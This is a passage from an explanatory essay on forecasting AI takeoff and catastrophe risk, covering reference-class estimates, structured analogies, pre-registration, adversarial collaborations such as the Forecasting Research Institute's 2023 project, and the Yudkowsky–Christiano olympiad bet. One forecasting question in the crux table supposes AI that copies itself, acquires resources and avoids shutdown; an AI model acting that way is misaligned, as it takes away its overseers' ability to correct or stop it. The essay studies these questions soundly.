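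Insurers can partly address the reference class problem because they make thousands of predictions. They can check whether about 10% of the people they gave a 10% chance of dying actually died, and repeat the check for smokers, women or people over sixty. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for many predictions made together but cannot solve it for an individual case, and AI takeoff is an individual case.

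### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070. His answers ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted the classes and combined them. He called the exercise rough and meant the figures as starting points. For a fifty-year period, five kinds of past case gave him these estimates:

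| Past cases | What he estimated | Weighted average | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | Share of other species it drives extinct | 6.7% | 0 to 67% |
| Inventions that might have seemed to threaten extinction | Chance that one causes human extinction | 3.9% | 0.6% to 6.3% |
| Products such as cars and medicines | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% | Almost 0 to 58.5% |
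| AI systems so far | Chance of eight billion deaths, extrapolated from past incidents | 0.07% | 0 to 0.1% |
| Other extinction threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% | 0 to 0.06% |

The first average is more than 1,200 times the last. Even within the first class, the rate depends on which species count as intelligent. About half of all species of large animals died out after humans arrived, so the rate is 50% if humans are the only member of the class. Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by other great apes, so he also divided that 50% by the eight living species of great ape and got 6.3%. Dividing the same 50% by 450 species of primate gave 0.1%.

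The result also depends on how the estimates are averaged. Across all five classes, an ordinary weighted average came to about 4%, while a geometric mean, which gives very small estimates far more influence, came to about 0.03%. A forecaster who fixes the classes in advance can still change the result by a factor of more than 100 by choosing the averaging method afterward.

The estimate for threatening inventions required a rule for events that nobody has ever seen. None of these inventions has caused human extinction, but a rate of exactly zero would be overconfident. Freitas-Groff used a standard formula that adds half a success and half a failure to the record. After *n* cases with *s* successes, the estimated rate is

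$$\frac{s + 0.5}{n + 1}, \qquad \text{which is } \frac{1}{2n+2} \text{ when } s = 0$$

He sorted the threatening inventions into distinct categories. His ten-year estimate implies that there were ten of them, which gives 1/22, or 4.5%.

This figure depends heavily on the formula's starting point, which is a 50% chance of extinction before counting any inventions. Another common rule, which adds a whole success and a whole failure, gives 8.3% after ten harmless categories. The result also depends on how one groups the inventions. When Freitas-Groff counted them individually, the estimate fell to 0.5%, which implies about 91 inventions. A third way of counting gave 5.9%, which implies seven or eight.

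Ten harmless categories do not rule out a much higher rate either, since humanity would have had a 1% chance of surviving all ten even if each had carried a 37% risk. The observation selection effect that distorts other records of human survival also applies here.

It is easier to estimate how often inventions change the world, because some have done so. Freitas-Groff picked out inventions that might have looked transformative beforehand and asked how many had an effect comparable to that of writing or the Industrial Revolution. He estimated a rate of 19.5% within ten years and 17.8% within fifty. The rate for a single set of inventions can't fall over time, so the two figures must come from different sets, presumably because some inventions are less than fifty years old. When he included every historic invention rather than just the promising ones, the rates fell to 1.4% and 1.3%.

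The 19.5% figure is one of the few available estimates of how often inventions that seem transformative turn out to be transformative. But Freitas-Groff already knew what the inventions had done when he judged which ones would have looked transformative. He also took them from a Wikipedia timeline of historic inventions, which is unlikely to include failed projects like the nuclear-powered aircraft. Both problems could make the rate too high.

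He knew that critics might call this reference class tennis. He replied that some classes are more plausible than others, and that a wide spread at least shows which comparison someone has to rely on to reach a given figure. On his numbers, the more weight someone puts on what humans did to other animals, the more worried they should be.

### How Davidson combined several classes

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson combined several reference classes to estimate how likely AGI was to arrive by 2036, which is a different question from how fast takeoff would be. He deliberately ignored how capable AI had become and based his forecast only on the history of other projects, the effort that had gone into AI since 1956, and the fact that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020.

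In the simplest version, each year of research is one attempt. The chance of success in the first year, which Davidson calls the first-trial probability, is 1/*N*. Each failure makes AGI look harder, so after *n* failed years the chance for the next year falls to 1/(*N* + *n*). By the end of 2020 there had been 65 failed years. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 is

$$\frac{N+64}{N+65} \times \frac{N+65}{N+66} \times \dots \times \frac{N+79}{N+80} = \frac{N+64}{N+80}$$

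The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 16/(*N* + 80). Davidson used four reference classes to choose *N*:

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | At least 1/3,000; conservatively 1/300; optimistically 1/50 | At least 0.5%; 4.2%; 12% |
| High-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more strictly 1/300 | Below 8.9%, or 4.2% |
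| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.6% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 6.4% |

The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, and both come from the first class, which Davidson considered the most relevant. He based that class partly on 11 scientific and technological successes, which had taken a median of 75 years. He acknowledged selection bias in this list and said he had tried to allow for it in his conservative estimate.

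By a rough calculation, about half of such projects would succeed within 75 years if the 11 successes were the whole class, but only about a quarter would if another 11 equally serious projects had never succeeded. Davidson's conservative estimate is similar to the lower figure, at 25% within 100 years, but the number of missing failures used here is a guess.

Davidson's reviewers proposed other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation, flying to the Moon and cheaply turning lead into gold. People did eventually fly to the Moon, but most of these ambitions remain unfulfilled. Davidson did not calculate the first-trial probability these classes would give. He said he had chosen his own four classes because he could get somewhat meaningful limits from them, not because they were the most relevant.

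He settled on a first-trial probability of about 1/300, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting researchers and computing power as well as calendar years raised his central estimate to about 8%. In a discussion of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the model, one reader called the first-trial probability "useless" because AI research has no clear first trial. Another replied that the model depends mostly on this probability and the reference classes behind it. This reply defends the mathematics, but it also means the most subjective part of the method determines most of the result.

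Forecasts based on AI itself now give much earlier dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power have central estimates in the 2030s. It also notes that the field has no resolved forecasts to check its methods against. Until it does, nobody can show that one of Davidson's classes was a better guide than another.

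### Structured analogies

Psychologists and forecasters have tested more disciplined ways of using past cases by applying them to questions with known answers. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, suspected that people usually find one case that supports their forecast and stop looking. For example, when the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, it relied on a comparison with the British port of Milford Haven. That port had not operated long enough to show it was safe. In 1996 a tanker ran aground near it and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

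They contrast this with a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was helping to design a course for Israeli schools. His colleagues expected to finish their proposal in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the most experienced of them to think of similar teams. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Their own project took eight. The colleague already knew about the failures but had not used them until Kahneman asked.

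Green and Armstrong's method has five steps:

1. An organiser writes a short, neutral description of the situation and a list of possible outcomes.
2. The organiser recruits experts who are likely to know of similar situations, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many similar cases as possible, without yet considering how close they are.
4. The expert lists similarities and differences, rates each case from 0 to 10, and notes which of the possible outcomes it matches.
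5. The organiser turns these answers into a forecast using a rule chosen beforehand.

Their rule was to take the outcome of whichever case the expert had rated most similar. They tested it on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover bid and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. Where necessary, they disguised conflicts that had already ended, and they discarded eight responses from experts who recognised the conflict.

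| Method | Forecasts that were correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Experts' own forecasts after listing similar cases | 42% |
| The rule, applied to the experts' cases | 46% |
| The rule, for experts who listed at least two cases | 56% |
| The rule, for experts who listed at least two and had direct experience of the closest | 60% |

The rule helped partly because experts sometimes ignored their own evidence. In 22 forecasts they chose an outcome that did not match their cases, and they were right only 25% of the time, whereas the rule would have been right 45% of the time. Green and Armstrong later tried four other rules that used all the cases, and these were right 39% or 40% of the time. If they had chosen the best-scoring rule after seeing the results, its 46% accuracy would have been less convincing.

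The test was small, and experts were not assigned to methods at random. Those who could not think of any similar case were moved into the "unaided" group. Experts who could list several cases may have been better forecasters anyway, although those with more years of experience did slightly worse than the rest. In the nurses' dispute, unaided judgement did better, by 73% to 57%.

A more basic weakness of the method for takeoff is that the experts recalled cases from memory and already knew how each had ended. The fixed rule limited what they could do with those cases, but it could not add cases they did not remember or had never heard of. For example, an expert who knows about Cortés but not Narváez would still supply Cortés.

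Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, tested similar ideas on business decisions. Their first study, of private-equity investors, found that forming a whole reference class of similar investments worked better than relying on a few familiar ones. In their second study, they forecast how much money films would make. A method they call similarity-based forecasting, which combines reference classes with judgements about individual cases, beat standard statistical models.

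In its simplest form, weighting by similarity multiplies each past result by its rating and divides the total by the sum of the ratings. Suppose three earlier films made $20 million, $60 million and $100 million, and a forecaster rates their similarity to a new one at 8, 4 and 1. The forecast is

$$\frac{8 \times 20 + 4 \times 60 + 1 \times 100}{8 + 4 + 1} = \$38 \text{ million}$$

An unweighted average would be $60 million. Film forecasters can test whether such ratings help, because studios release new films every week. Takeoff forecasters have no such check, and anyone who knows which past changes were sudden can get almost any answer by adjusting the ratings. With one sudden case and one gradual one, ratings of 9 and 1 give a 90% chance of sudden change, and swapping the ratings gives 10%.

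The order of the steps matters. McKinsey Quarterly describes film executives who build a detailed case for their own project and often look at other data only after forming an impression. Someone who has already decided that AI resembles the atomic bomb will probably rate other cases to fit that view.

### Pre-registration

Pre-registration means recording the cases, measures and analysis publicly before looking at the results. It is most familiar from medicine, where it prevents researchers who test a drug on twenty symptoms from reporting only the one that improved.

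Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large trials of heart treatments funded by one American government institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published after 2000, when researchers had to register their trials. In psychology, Anne Scheel and colleagues found that 96% of ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of studies that journals had accepted before anyone knew the results. These comparisons are not experiments, and the treatments and research questions may also have differed, but the differences in results are very large.

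Historical analogies are closer to qualitative research, in which people study interviews, documents or a few detailed cases. These researchers often change their plans as they learn more, and some worry that pre-registration would prevent this. In 2020 Tamarinde Haven and colleagues asked 48 researchers what a registration form for qualitative studies should contain, and settled on 13 items. On the form, researchers state how they will choose cases, when they will stop collecting material, how they will analyse it and how their own position might affect the study.

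A qualitative registration works mainly as a dated record. A historian might register a plan to study every Spanish contract of conquest and then discover that some expeditions sailed with only a governor's permission. The historian could add these expeditions, as long as the record showed when and why, and report the success rate with and without them. Readers would then know whether the historian added them before or after looking up how they ended.

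Researchers can also register what they expect to find in sources they have not read, as Kokotajlo did informally with Prescott's history of Mexico. They should say which passages would count for or against each prediction, and have someone else score the predictions.

### When everybody knows how the story ended

Researchers register a medical trial before its patients have recovered or died. A forecaster choosing historical analogies already knows some of the outcomes, such as the Wright brothers' flight in 1903. The forecaster could try several reference classes in private and register only the most convenient one, and the registration date would still be accurate.

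Knowing how a case ended can bias even honest researchers. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each possible result had been. People who weren't told the result put the probability of a British victory at about 34%, while those told that the British had won put it at 57%. In a later experiment, asking people to ignore what they knew made little difference. Someone asked today whether powered flight looked promising in 1900 has the same problem, because they know that it succeeded.

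AI Impacts, Sempere, Davidson and Freitas-Groff all chose or judged cases when they already knew the outcomes. Their figures therefore cannot replace a pre-registered base rate for takeoff, however careful the later calculations were.

Researchers can partly avoid this bias by taking their cases from a list that somebody else compiled for another purpose. Sempere's Wikipedia list meets that standard, but its editors knew which technologies had succeeded. A list that predates the outcomes is better, such as the Spanish crown's contracts or the hundred innovations that Kahn and Wiener expected in 1967. Researchers still have to choose the list, and may know roughly what it will show. They can reduce the influence of that knowledge by using several lists and promising to report all of them.

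Researchers can also separate the people who choose the cases from those who judge them. One person can gather the records, and another can remove names and endings before passing them to coders who do not know the hypothesis. Green and Armstrong's disguises mostly worked because few people remember a particular pay dispute. Disguising the atomic bomb would be much harder. Coders should therefore say whether they recognise a case, so researchers can report the results with and without the recognised ones.

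Researchers should also check how far the coders agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two coders sort 100 technologies, and each calls 10 of them sudden. If both were guessing, they would still agree on about 82, mostly because they both call nearly everything gradual. Agreement on 90 sounds impressive, but it is only 8 of the 18 points available above chance:

$$\frac{90 - 82}{100 - 82} = 44\%$$

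Even with the cases and coding settled, different analyses can give different answers. In one project, 29 teams analysed the same data to see whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. For historical analogies, a researcher can list every reasonable definition of the class and of success, and publish the result under each. The table of Spanish conquest contracts, where the success rate ran from 13% to 100%, is a small example. Counting how many definitions support each result does not settle the question, because ten variations on an irrelevant class do not outweigh one relevant class. Somebody also still has to decide which definitions are reasonable.

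The most convincing registrations concern results that nobody has seen. In the 1990s the economist David Neumark submitted a plan for studying a rise in the American minimum wage. The rise was public knowledge, but the government had not yet released the employment data he needed to measure its effect. A researcher studying takeoff could similarly register a measure that nobody has yet extracted from the archives. The researcher could also list hundreds of current research projects and check on them in ten years, though the answer might arrive too late to be useful.

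### A specimen protocol

The following protocol covers one part of the takeoff question, namely how often machines went from matching a skilled worker's speed at a job to doing it ten times as fast within ten years.

1. **Cases.** Draw 300 jobs at random from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* that the US government published in 1939, which defines about 17,500. Publish the method of drawing them first.
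2. **Exclusions.** Drop a job only if nobody could measure its output. Keep jobs that no machine has ever matched, and report their number separately.
3. **Measure.** Start the clock in the first year in which a machine produces acceptable work as fast as a skilled worker. Stop it when a machine reaches ten times that speed.
4. **Coding.** One researcher gathers the records. Another removes names and replaces the dates with numbered years. Two coders who do not know the purpose of the study then find both events independently, and a third settles disagreements.
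5. **Missing records.** Calculate the result twice, first counting every unclear case as fast and then counting every one as slow.
6. **Variations.** Repeat the calculation with thresholds of three and a hundred times the worker's speed, with periods of two and thirty years, and with cost in place of speed. Publish all 18 results.
7. **Interpretation.** State beforehand how the main result would change a forecast. A researcher might decide that a rate below 5% would halve the odds of a fast takeoff and that a rate above 30% would double them.
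8. **Changes.** Date and explain every departure from the plan.

The answer would be imprecise. If 60 of the 300 jobs had usable records and six of those were fast, the estimated rate would be 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 20%.

The list has its own survivorship problem. The dictionary would omit any job that machines had eliminated by 1939, and those could include some of the fastest cases. Repeating the study with occupations from a nineteenth-century census would partly correct this.

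A critic could also object that machines took over these jobs one at a time, whereas a general AI might improve at most of them at once. Registering a class in advance doesn't resolve that objection, because the dispute is about which class AI belongs to. The critic could register a different class, such as the arrival of more intelligent species, but would have to decide whether to count the other apes before looking at the outcomes.

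## Adversarial collaboration between people who expect different takeoffs

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree run one study together and agree on its questions and tests beforehand. Two people who expect different takeoffs could instead each pre-register an honest plan, but they might still disagree as much as before.

### Kahneman's joint work with his critics

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined the term "adversarial collaboration." He disliked the usual academic quarrel, in which a critic attacks a paper, the author replies, the critic answers the reply, and nobody admits a mistake.

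One of Daniel Kahneman's first adversarial collaborations, published in 2001, concerned a famous experiment he had run with Amos Tversky. They had described a politically active woman called Linda, and most people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig thought people would stop making this error if researchers asked how many women like Linda fitted each description and worded the question less ambiguously. He and Kahneman stated their predictions, and a third psychologist, Barbara Mellers, arbitrated. The first experiment mostly favoured Kahneman, but the two men disagreed about why, and two more experiments did not settle the disagreement.

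A later attempt went better. In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that people's day-to-day happiness stops rising once they earn about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that it keeps rising well beyond that. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, again with Mellers's help, and reported in 2023 that both findings were partly right. Happiness levelled off only among the least happy fifth of people, at around $100,000. The 2010 questions detected misery well but distinguished poorly between contented people and very happy ones.

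Adversarial collaboration is useful for historical analogies mainly because each side can object to the other's cases. Someone who wants Cortés on a list of small forces that attacked large societies would have to accept a rule that also admits de Soto, whose expedition failed. An opponent has a strong motive to look for such failures. Ideally, the two sides agree on the cases and measures before either knows the result, but this is as difficult as it is in pre-registration when the events are famous, because both sides already know how they turned out.

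But a test that both sides accept may not be very good. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a study from a similar project on theories of consciousness, explains that rival theories often try to explain different things. An experiment may test one theory directly, while supporters of the others need extra assumptions to make any prediction. Tests for which everyone can make a prediction may therefore concern side issues.

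Adversarial collaboration doesn't reliably change minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked researchers who had tried it whether they or their opponents had shifted their beliefs. About 34% described some change and 24% described none. About 41% gave more complicated answers, such as that the work had shown when each side's intuition holds.

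### The 2023 project on AI risk

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, co-wrote that survey and worked on the Forecasting Research Institute's attempts to apply the method to AI. In the first, a 2022 tournament, superforecasters and specialists spent four months discussing threats to humanity. The typical superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the typical AI expert put it at 3%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

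Some critics thought the participants hadn't engaged with each other enough, so the institute ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in detail in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* and published a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

The project had 22 participants. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two specialists, all of whom had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended many of them.

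Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the typical concerned participant for 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each of them had a call with someone from the other group. The callers had to summarise each other's views and then look for questions that might settle the dispute.

The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The estimates hardly converged:

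| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about five percentage points, but little of that change came from the debate. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments and the public were starting to pay attention to AI. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the response of policymakers and the public.

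Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. In a survey at the end, each group described the other's best arguments much as that group described them itself. But the organisers had chosen people because they disagreed strongly, so the result is weak evidence about how often debate changes the minds of people with less settled views.

### Questions that might have changed their minds

The participants' main task was to find cruxes. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's mind about the main dispute. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising, nearly all of which will have answers by 2030. For each question, they estimated the chance that the answer would be yes and what they would then think of the risk. The table gives the medians for some of these:

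| Question | Chance of yes: concerned / sceptics | Risk of catastrophe if yes: concerned / sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Will METR or a similar group find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown? | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% |
| Will the computing power needed for a leading result in a major AI field fall 100-fold within a month? | 15% / 2% | 32% / 0.3% |
| Will at least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates? | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% |
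| Will the typical superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more? | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% |
| Will the US economy grow by at least 4% a year on average from 2023 to 2030? | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.1% |
| Will the world economy grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070? | 43% / 2% | 26% / 0.5% |

The METR question did most to bring the groups together, but even its effect was small. The report illustrates this with a sceptic and a concerned participant, under the aliases Blake and Yael, who were 22.7 percentage points apart. If METR found these abilities, their gap would *grow* to 30.3 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. If it did not, the gap would shrink to 19.2. Combining their forecasts gives about a 22% chance of a yes, so the gap they should expect is

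$$0.222 \times 30.3 + 0.778 \times 19.2 \approx 21.7 \text{ points}$$

That gap is only about one point smaller than before. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and put the reduction at about 5%. Most of the reduction would come from concerned people becoming less worried after years without bad news.

The sceptics' low estimates also limited how much they could expect to change their minds. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone at 0.1% should therefore see at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%.

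For each group, the most informative question about the period to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was about superforecasters, and the concerned group's was about alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. A change of mind among those researchers would not have moved the typical sceptic at all, so that question was likely to drive the two groups further apart.

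The question about a 100-fold gain in efficiency bears most directly on takeoff. Both groups thought such a gain would probably mean that AI had learned to improve itself, and nearly everyone said it would make them more worried. Growth above 15% was a much less useful crux because participants disagreed about what it would mean. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. Some reasoned that an economy growing that fast must have its AI under control.

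These hypothetical answers were not very stable. When the concerned group spent ten minutes estimating the risk if AI killed increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, their median was 37%. When they spent about an hour on nearly the same question, it was 17%, below their starting estimate. They had also expected new AI policies to make little difference to their views, but several changed their estimates because of policy news during the project.

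The institute has continued to look for better cruxes. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 more forecasting questions.

### Different views of what history makes normal

Both the concerned participants and the sceptics gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work. But the typical concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the typical sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics thought that a long tail of tasks would still require people, that robots would lag behind, and that society might choose not to use the most powerful systems. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what happens after AI reaches roughly human level, which is close to a disagreement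 about the speed of takeoff.

The groups also started from different historical comparisons. Sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others extinct. Participants also mentioned the Industrial Revolution, the effect of earlier technologies on growth, and the fear that computers would fail in the year 2000.

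Each comparison put the burden of proof on the other side. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out this century, while the concerned group thought it was that humans could survive alongside something much more intelligent than themselves.

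A concerned participant called Teshi described this as a difference between assuming success and assuming failure. If extinction requires five independent things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance, the risk is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. But if survival requires five independent things to go right, each with a 50% chance, the risk is about 97%. Each group could fairly accuse the other of choosing the list of steps that suited its own view.

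In one call, a concerned participant named Wesley compared humanity to the driver of a car whose engine keeps getting more powerful. The driver has not crashed yet, but that is poor evidence that the journey will end safely. Blake replied that a crash would not surprise him, but predicting extinction by 2100 was like predicting a crash within one particular tenth of a mile. Wesley thought reference classes were less useful for AI than for most forecasts, while Blake thought the world was too complicated for anyone to trust a detailed theory of how it would end.

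At least one participant in the concerned group lowered an estimate because they learned more about how often other species died out once humans appeared. But the project's cruxes concerned future events, and the participants did not draw up a shared list of past cases or count outcomes. They were the right opponents to test the comparison with species, but they did not use adversarial collaboration to test it.

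The choice of outcome may also have made the groups look further apart than they were. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote in a comment on the institute's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, that he thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome. When the institute asked about a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, the median estimates were much closer, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The concerned group expected most of this danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period.

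### Common ground between AI 2027 and its critics

A less formal collaboration began in July 2025 at a workshop in Washington, where Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, met Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* with Arvind Narayanan. For two days they and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future, and they were surprised to find none.

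Carlini then drafted a joint article, which Narayanan and two more of the scenario's authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, helped revise. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The article defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply.

| Subject | What they agreed | What they left open |
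|---|---|---|
| AI before strong AGI | It will spread gradually and work mostly as a tool | How soon this period ends |
| Benchmarks | AI may beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | How much this reveals about real jobs |
| Everyday tasks | AI may still be unreliable at booking a flight in 2029 | Whether this will take years or decades to fix |
| Strong AGI | It probably won't arrive before 2029 | Whether developers can build it in a laboratory or need slow feedback from the real world |
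| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, and AI should not control critical systems yet | Whether other safeguards would be enough for very capable AI |
| Automated AI research | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether automation would cause an explosion in ability |

Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that AI would not be a normal technology if strong AGI arrived within a decade, but this apparent concession is close to a matter of definition. They don't expect strong AGI that soon, and said their view would have failed if it did arrive by then.

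Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had also moved towards later dates. When the scenario was published in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2028, while Lifland and Larsen both said 2031. By November, Kokotajlo's date was 2030, Lifland's was 2035 and Larsen's was 2033. They attributed the change to events since publication and improvements in their forecasting model, so the later dates are not evidence that the collaboration persuaded them.

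The two sides disagreed about which historical class AI belongs to. Both accepted that AI would be at least as important as the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to follow the path of earlier general-purpose technologies, while *AI 2027* predicted that it would become more important than any other technology ever developed. Both sides could agree on the comparison with the internet because it implies little about what happens later.

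Agreement between opponents also doesn't make a prediction accurate. These opponents all expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In May 2026, *The Decoder* reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős had proposed in 1946. They may have had laboratory science in mind, but this result came much sooner than their forecast suggested.

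### The bet on the mathematical olympiad

Opponents can also publish dated predictions and wait, which takes much less effort than months of supervised debate. Yudkowsky and Christiano did this after their 2021 discussion. They looked for a question on which their views of takeoff implied different forecasts, and eventually chose whether AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave this a probability of at least 16%, and Christiano gave it less than 8%.

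Yudkowsky won the bet because of the OpenAI and Google DeepMind results of July 2025. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the superforecasters had expected AI to win gold in 2035, and the specialists had expected it in 2030.

No money was at stake. Christiano said in advance that Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit, which means that the odds in his favour would double. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should therefore move from 50% to

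$$\frac{0.16}{0.16 + 0.08} = 67\%$$

for Yudkowsky. If AI had failed, the same person would have moved only to about 52% for Christiano, because both men had expected failure. It would take five independent wins of this size in a row to bring the figure to 97%.

Christiano had also given AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem on any year's exam by 2025. He fixed a rule for identifying that problem from its position and subject. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems solved problem 6, which only five contestants had managed, though they took far longer than the contest allows. But under Christiano's rule, problem 3 counted as the hardest that year, and they failed to solve it. In 2025 problem 6 counted, and neither of the systems that reached gold-medal standard solved it. Christiano's forecast was therefore closer on the hardest problem, although Yudkowsky's was closer on the medal.

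In February 2022 Christiano wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of a very fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he thought it would be weak evidence about their main dispute, because few people had worked on proving theorems by computer, the work had little economic value, and there was hardly any trend to extend. His theory allows for jumps in neglected fields, so a surprise in a crowded and profitable industry would have been a better test. The two men had not found a suitable question of that kind on which they disagreed.

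### How AI 2027's early predictions have scored

*AI 2027* made many dated predictions, some exact enough to check. It predicted that the best AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The best published score was about 75% that August and about 81% by the end of November. It also predicted a score of 65% on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded that score in November.

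In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. At that pace, progress that the scenario fits into 12 months would take about 18.5 months. The forecasters were grading their own work, as Kurzweil had, though their finding that they had been too optimistic does not obviously flatter them.

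Even a perfect score would be only weak evidence that they are right about takeoff. Their scenario becomes extreme only after AI takes over AI research, and until then their critics also expect scores on existing tests to rise quickly. Suppose one year's results had a 70% chance of occurring under the fast-takeoff view and a 60% chance under the gradual view. Someone who began undecided should then move only from 50% to 54% in favour of a fast takeoff.

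Slow early progress would not settle the disagreement either, because it could delay the automation of AI research by several years without showing how fast progress would be afterwards. Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff is also hard to test early. It requires the world economy to double in four years before it first doubles in one, and nobody can tell whether that has happened until the change is well under way.

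Better tests would concern the years just before that point, when Christiano and Yudkowsky expected AI to have very different effects on the economy. Other useful questions are how much faster AI companies' own research becomes as they hand more of it to AI, and whether shortages of computing power or real-world data hold it back. In the joint article, both sides said they were working on measures to distinguish their two futures.

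### Panels that ask about takeoff

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys several hundred AI researchers, economists and other specialists in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In results published in November 2025, the average expert gave a 23% chance that progress by 2030 would be "rapid", with AI outperforming any software engineer and compressing years of research into days or weeks. The average for "slow" progress, which would leave AI a useful assistant, was 28%. The typical expert expected AI's effect by 2040 to be comparable to that of electricity or the car.

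These answers concern how capable and important AI will be by a certain date, so they bear on takeoff only indirectly. A rapid result in 2030 could come from years of steady improvement or from a sudden jump in 2029. Because the institute asks the same people repeatedly, it can at least check their short-term forecasts and see whether the more accurate forecasters also expect faster change.

AI Impacts asked about takeoff in a 2022 survey of AI researchers. It told them to assume that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked how soon after that machines would become *vastly* better at every profession. The typical researcher gave a 10% chance that this would happen within two years and a 60% chance within thirty. No one can score those answers until machines reach the level the survey assumed.
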